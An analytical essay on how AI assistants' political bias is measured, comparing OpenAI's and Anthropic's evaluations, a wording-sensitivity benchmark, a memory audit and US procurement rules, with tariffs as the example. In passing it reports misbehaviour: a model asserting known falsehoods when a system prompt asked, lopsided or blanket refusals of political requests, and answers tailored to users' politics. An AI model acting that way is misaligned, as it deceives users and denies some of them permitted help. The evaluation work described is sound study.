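Suppose a reader asks a market-oriented and an intervention-oriented assistant what tariffs have done to the US economy. The market-oriented assistant writes:

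> By the usual estimate, American importers bore about 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. An earlier round in 2018–19 lowered manufacturing employment by 1.8% by making parts and materials more expensive, and foreign retaliation lowered it by another 1.0%. By 2023, the regions those earlier tariffs protected had no measurable gain in jobs. In 2018, none of the economists on a University of Chicago panel agreed that new steel and aluminium tariffs would make Americans better off.

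The intervention-oriented assistant writes:

> By a conservative estimate, competition from China accounts for a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The protection that American industries received in 2018–19 raised manufacturing employment by 0.3%. When the government raised duties again in 2025, foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the cost, by one estimate. A Chicago Fed comparison of 57 industries found no statistically significant job losses from higher input costs.

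Every sentence in both answers agrees with the research behind it, but both answers omit relevant findings. The job figures for 2018–19 come from a single study, which estimated one gain and two losses. The market-oriented answer leaves out the 0.3% gain, but this barely changes the total. The intervention-oriented answer leaves out the losses, which makes a net loss of 2.6% look like a gain. It also gives only half of the Chicago Fed's result, leaving out that the comparison found no significant job gains from protection either. The market-oriented answer's worst omission is the harm from Chinese competition, which a reader needs to know about to understand why anyone would want tariffs.

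An answer that includes all these findings can still tilt through emphasis. "Steelworkers gained jobs, although other manufacturers lost more" and "Manufacturers lost jobs, although steelworkers gained some" contain the same facts. The net loss of 2.6% also sounds larger as "about 320,000 jobs". "Import taxes" suggests a cost to the reader, while "protection" suggests a benefit. An article can also tilt by quoting only steel producers, or only the firms that buy steel, even if every quote is accurate.

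One way to measure the loss is coverage, the share of the findings needed for a fair answer that a given answer includes. If a grader lists all the findings in the two answers above, each answer scores 100% for accuracy and about 50% for coverage. But someone has to decide which findings belong on the list and how much each one counts, and a protectionist and a free-trader would draw up different lists. The tests that AI companies have published rely on an LLM judge's impression instead of a list.

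### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On border policy, for instance, the charged liberal question calls the militarisation of the border racist, and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the army isn't there. An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of bias. The examples here are invented:

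| Axis | What it would catch in an answer about tariffs |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Putting a user's phrase "unfair trade" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Meeting an angry question about greedy protected industries with more anger |
| Personal political expression | "I think we need higher tariffs" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Either of the two answers above |
| Political refusals | Declining to discuss tariffs for no good reason |

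Of OpenAI's axes, asymmetric coverage comes closest to capturing answers that are true but one-sided. OpenAI points out that selective evidence and one-sided framing can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct". The axis applies only when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side.

In October 2025, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models, then new, scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score 0, so 0 is not a natural baseline. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

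OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were the same, 0.01% of all answers would be about one political answer in 575. That is still rare, but the estimate depends on the judge noticing what an answer left out.

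The test would miss slant that enters through web search, which OpenAI excluded because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. That is a large gap for tariffs, where a useful answer needs current figures. Grok's reliance on campaign groups' websites shows how much search results can matter. The test also varies the slant of the question but not the information the model has about the person asking. Finally, an OpenAI model scored the company's products against OpenAI's standard of objectivity, so any slant in that standard wouldn't appear in the scores.

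### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to paired prompts, which make the same kind of request from opposing political sides. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories. An LLM judge decides whether the model engaged equally well with both requests, with similar depth and similarly strong evidence. A model would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The judge separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

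In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Claude.ai's system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that would be about 23 failures instead of 69. The gain came mostly from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports a slight improvement over Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair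 Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October.

The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI, could not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error behind Anthropic's 99% figure. The site tested 36 pairs of its own, and judges from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 or 36 of them and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but don't confirm it, because a model that was even-handed on 95% of pairs would fail only about two of 36. When the site repeated a few prompts, it found a clearer asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which declined the Republican version of a request for an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten.

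Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because the judge is not perfectly reliable. In Anthropic's 2025 checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar task, though models may agree more partly because they overlook the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes disagreements in which GPT-5 passed a pair where one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

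A more basic limit is that a model can treat two requests equally without giving a balanced answer to either. If one user asks for the case against tariffs and another for the case in favour, the two answers at the start of this discussion would probably pass as a pair, since they are about equally long and equally well supported. The separate measure of opposing views would catch them, but the standard there is much lower. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The paired test also doesn't check facts, and it can't be applied to a neutral question, such as what tariffs have done to the economy, because that question has no opposite. Readers who ask neutral questions have the least warning that an answer may be one-sided.

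Some researchers ask users whether a model's answers seem slanted. Political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This method measures whether people on both sides feel fairly treated, which company tests leave out. It can't show whether they are right, because a user who believes that foreigners pay the whole tariff may well see slant in a correct answer.

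### How wording tilts an answer

A model's answer can take on a stance even if no operator has supplied one. *Framing the Narrative* introduced a test called POLI-SHIFT, which measures how far a user's wording moves a model. Researchers in London, Zürich and Bologna wrote pairs of questions on ten contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair ask the same thing in different political vocabularies, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The researchers put the questions to ten models, five times each.

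The wording alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Each figure is an average of two formats. Open models reversed on 24.0% of pairs in multiple choice but on 9.8% when they answered in their own words, which is closer to ordinary use. The 9.8% figure is less certain, since it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which LLM judge scored the answers.

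The closed models' average mostly reflects GPT-6 Luna. On multiple choice, it reversed on 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on less than 1%. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing whether a model is open or closed. Some reversals may be chance, because models occasionally contradict themselves when asked the identical question twice. But chance can't explain why, in all ten models and both formats, the average answer moved toward the side whose vocabulary the question used.

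The paired terms differ slightly in meaning. Calling a migrant "illegal" asserts something that calling them "undocumented" doesn't, so a model that responds to the difference isn't simply making an error. But a user who picks up a word from the news probably doesn't mean it as an instruction about which side to support.

Assumptions in a question shifted the answers more than word choice did. A question about immigration might, for instance, mention either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. On a five-point scale, the open models' answers differed by an average of 1.22 points when the assumptions were opposed and 0.88 points when only the vocabulary was. When users described themselves as liberal or conservative, the gap ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

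The topics didn't include tariffs or minimum wages, and the effect of vocabulary varied by topic, from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on the war in Gaza. So the size of the effect for "import tax" and "protection" is unknown, but an operator could measure it with a few dozen pairs.

### How memory tilts an answer

Many assistants also remember earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton University audit that tested the effect of this memory in people's own accounts. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension asked ChatGPT the same political questions, including how the tariffs had affected the country, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

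Two LLM judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. Asking ChatGPT the same question twice with the same memory setting shows how much its answers vary even when the setting doesn't change. For example, if answers with and without memory differ by 0.6 points on average, and two answers with the same setting differ by 0.5, the effect of memory is only 0.1 points.

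Memory added slant by 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. It also moved answers toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, though this result is less certain (p < 0.05). These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect some numbers to change as they refine the method.

The average change was small, but some answers changed a lot. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting, and the sources and tone barely changed. The researchers therefore infer that the slant came from what the answers emphasised, having ruled out the other explanations they measured.

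The emphasis could have an innocent cause, such as an effort to be relevant. An assistant might reasonably begin with the effect of tariffs on import costs for a user who has often asked about running a small shop, and with factory jobs for a user who has written about being laid off. But people's concerns tend to correlate with their politics, so relevance alone could produce a partisan pattern. The two users would come away with different impressions of the same policy, and neither could notice the difference without seeing the other's answer.

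Endorsements are the wrong thing to watch for, because people rarely ask a model how to vote. Anthropic found that such requests made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations, and that people more often asked for information, such as where candidates stand on an issue.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can't detect whether a model answers differently depending on the user's politics because, as Timoneda points out, both use single questions and vary the prompt but not the user. Timoneda's scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about abortion. GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, Grok adapted only to conservatives, and Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never for anyone else, though it didn't move toward their views.

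### What companies and governments allow

Both companies apply these standards to their default products, but their published rules let business customers depart from them. For instance, customers who use Claude through Anthropic's developer interface can have it reflect their own values and perspectives if they comply with the usage policy.

Anthropic's rule against deception sets the outer limit. Under that rule, the *Harbour Courier* could publish the market-oriented answer about tariffs as an editorial but should not present it as a neutral summary. Models may not follow such limits reliably. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low.

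President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful about facts, to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no right-wing example, so its choice of illustration is one-sided.

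The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the end user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, and it doesn't regulate what companies sell to private customers.

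The Office of Management and Budget issued the procurement guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. It told them to write the principles into contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card, along with a way for users to report bad answers.

A hidden instruction to oppose tariffs could be acceptable under OpenAI's rules, but it would fail the order's test unless users could readily find it.

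Federal contracts also give companies a commercial reason to look neutral. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's decision to publish its even-handedness test as a response to the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". This incentive is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Whether neutrality is attainable

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests give some support to Fisher and colleagues' argument that neutrality is impossible. OpenAI's model answers were not perfectly objective by the company's own rules. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that the more aspects of even-handedness a test covers, the fewer models will pass. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms where possible, but in some disputes each side considers the other's term loaded, and no third term is in common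 use.

Some models can still be more neutral than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. The gap between 66% and 97% on the same pairs is too large to dismiss as a matter of definition. Someone who objects that the test reflects its designers' idea of fairness still has to explain why a model should write three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. In practice, the tests help remove differences in treatment that nobody could defend.

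Giving two claims equal space suggests that they have similar support. When they don't, the result is *false balance*. For example, economists disagree about how much of the 2025 tariffs American importers paid, but nobody credible says they paid none. An answer that gave half its space to the claim that importers paid nothing would mislead readers, even if it correctly attributed every claim to the politicians who make it.

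A test that rewards similarly strong evidence for both sides could push a model toward this mistake. For example, one prompt might ask for evidence that the 2018–19 tariffs revived manufacturing employment, and another for evidence that they didn't. An honest model would give much more evidence in response to the second prompt, and a judge might mark it down for the difference.

Both companies try to avoid the problem by limiting balance to certain questions. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI's coverage rule refers to multiple legitimate viewpoints. This is sensible, but people can still dispute who decides when a consensus exists. A developer with a political lean could declare contested questions settled, which would be harder to spot than a biased answer. A consensus can also be wrong, as it was about Chinese imports.

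Covering each view in proportion to its evidence is better than giving all views equal space or saying nothing, but this rule works only for questions of fact. The evidence on who pays a tariff can strongly favor one answer and still leave open how much more people should pay for goods to preserve a factory town. The case for equal treatment is much stronger for questions of value like this one.

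### Open stance or hidden lean

If some lean is unavoidable, a company can disclose it or keep trying to reduce it. The argument for disclosure is that readers who know an assistant favours free trade can give less weight to what it writes and look elsewhere for the other side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure card halved a chatbot's influence on its users, which suggests that people do make this adjustment when they know what a model is meant to do. Readers can't adjust for an undisclosed lean in this way, and it may be more persuasive because the assistant presents itself as neutral.

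One good argument against relying on disclosure is that the card also reduced the influence of true claims. Readers who see a label such as "market-oriented" know that something may be missing but not what, so they can't correct for it without doing their own research. An operator may also feel free to be more one-sided once it has warned people. Finally, a stance is easy to disclose only when somebody has written it down. ChatGPT's memory has no editorial line that OpenAI could print on a card, and neither does a lean that comes from training data.

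Disclosure therefore suits the *Courier* better than it suits a general assistant. The newspaper has a known position, and its readers chose it. People use a general assistant for tasks from recipes to tax questions, and most don't choose it for its political outlook. Its developer would do better to keep reducing the lean and to report the lean that remains, by topic and type of user, in a form outsiders can check.

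Besides labeling its articles, the *Courier* could have its assistant attach a short list of the strongest findings that the editorial left out, with their sources. For the market-oriented answer on tariffs, the list would include the damage from Chinese competition and the estimate that foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 duties. A protectionist paper would have to list the job losses from retaliation and more expensive parts.
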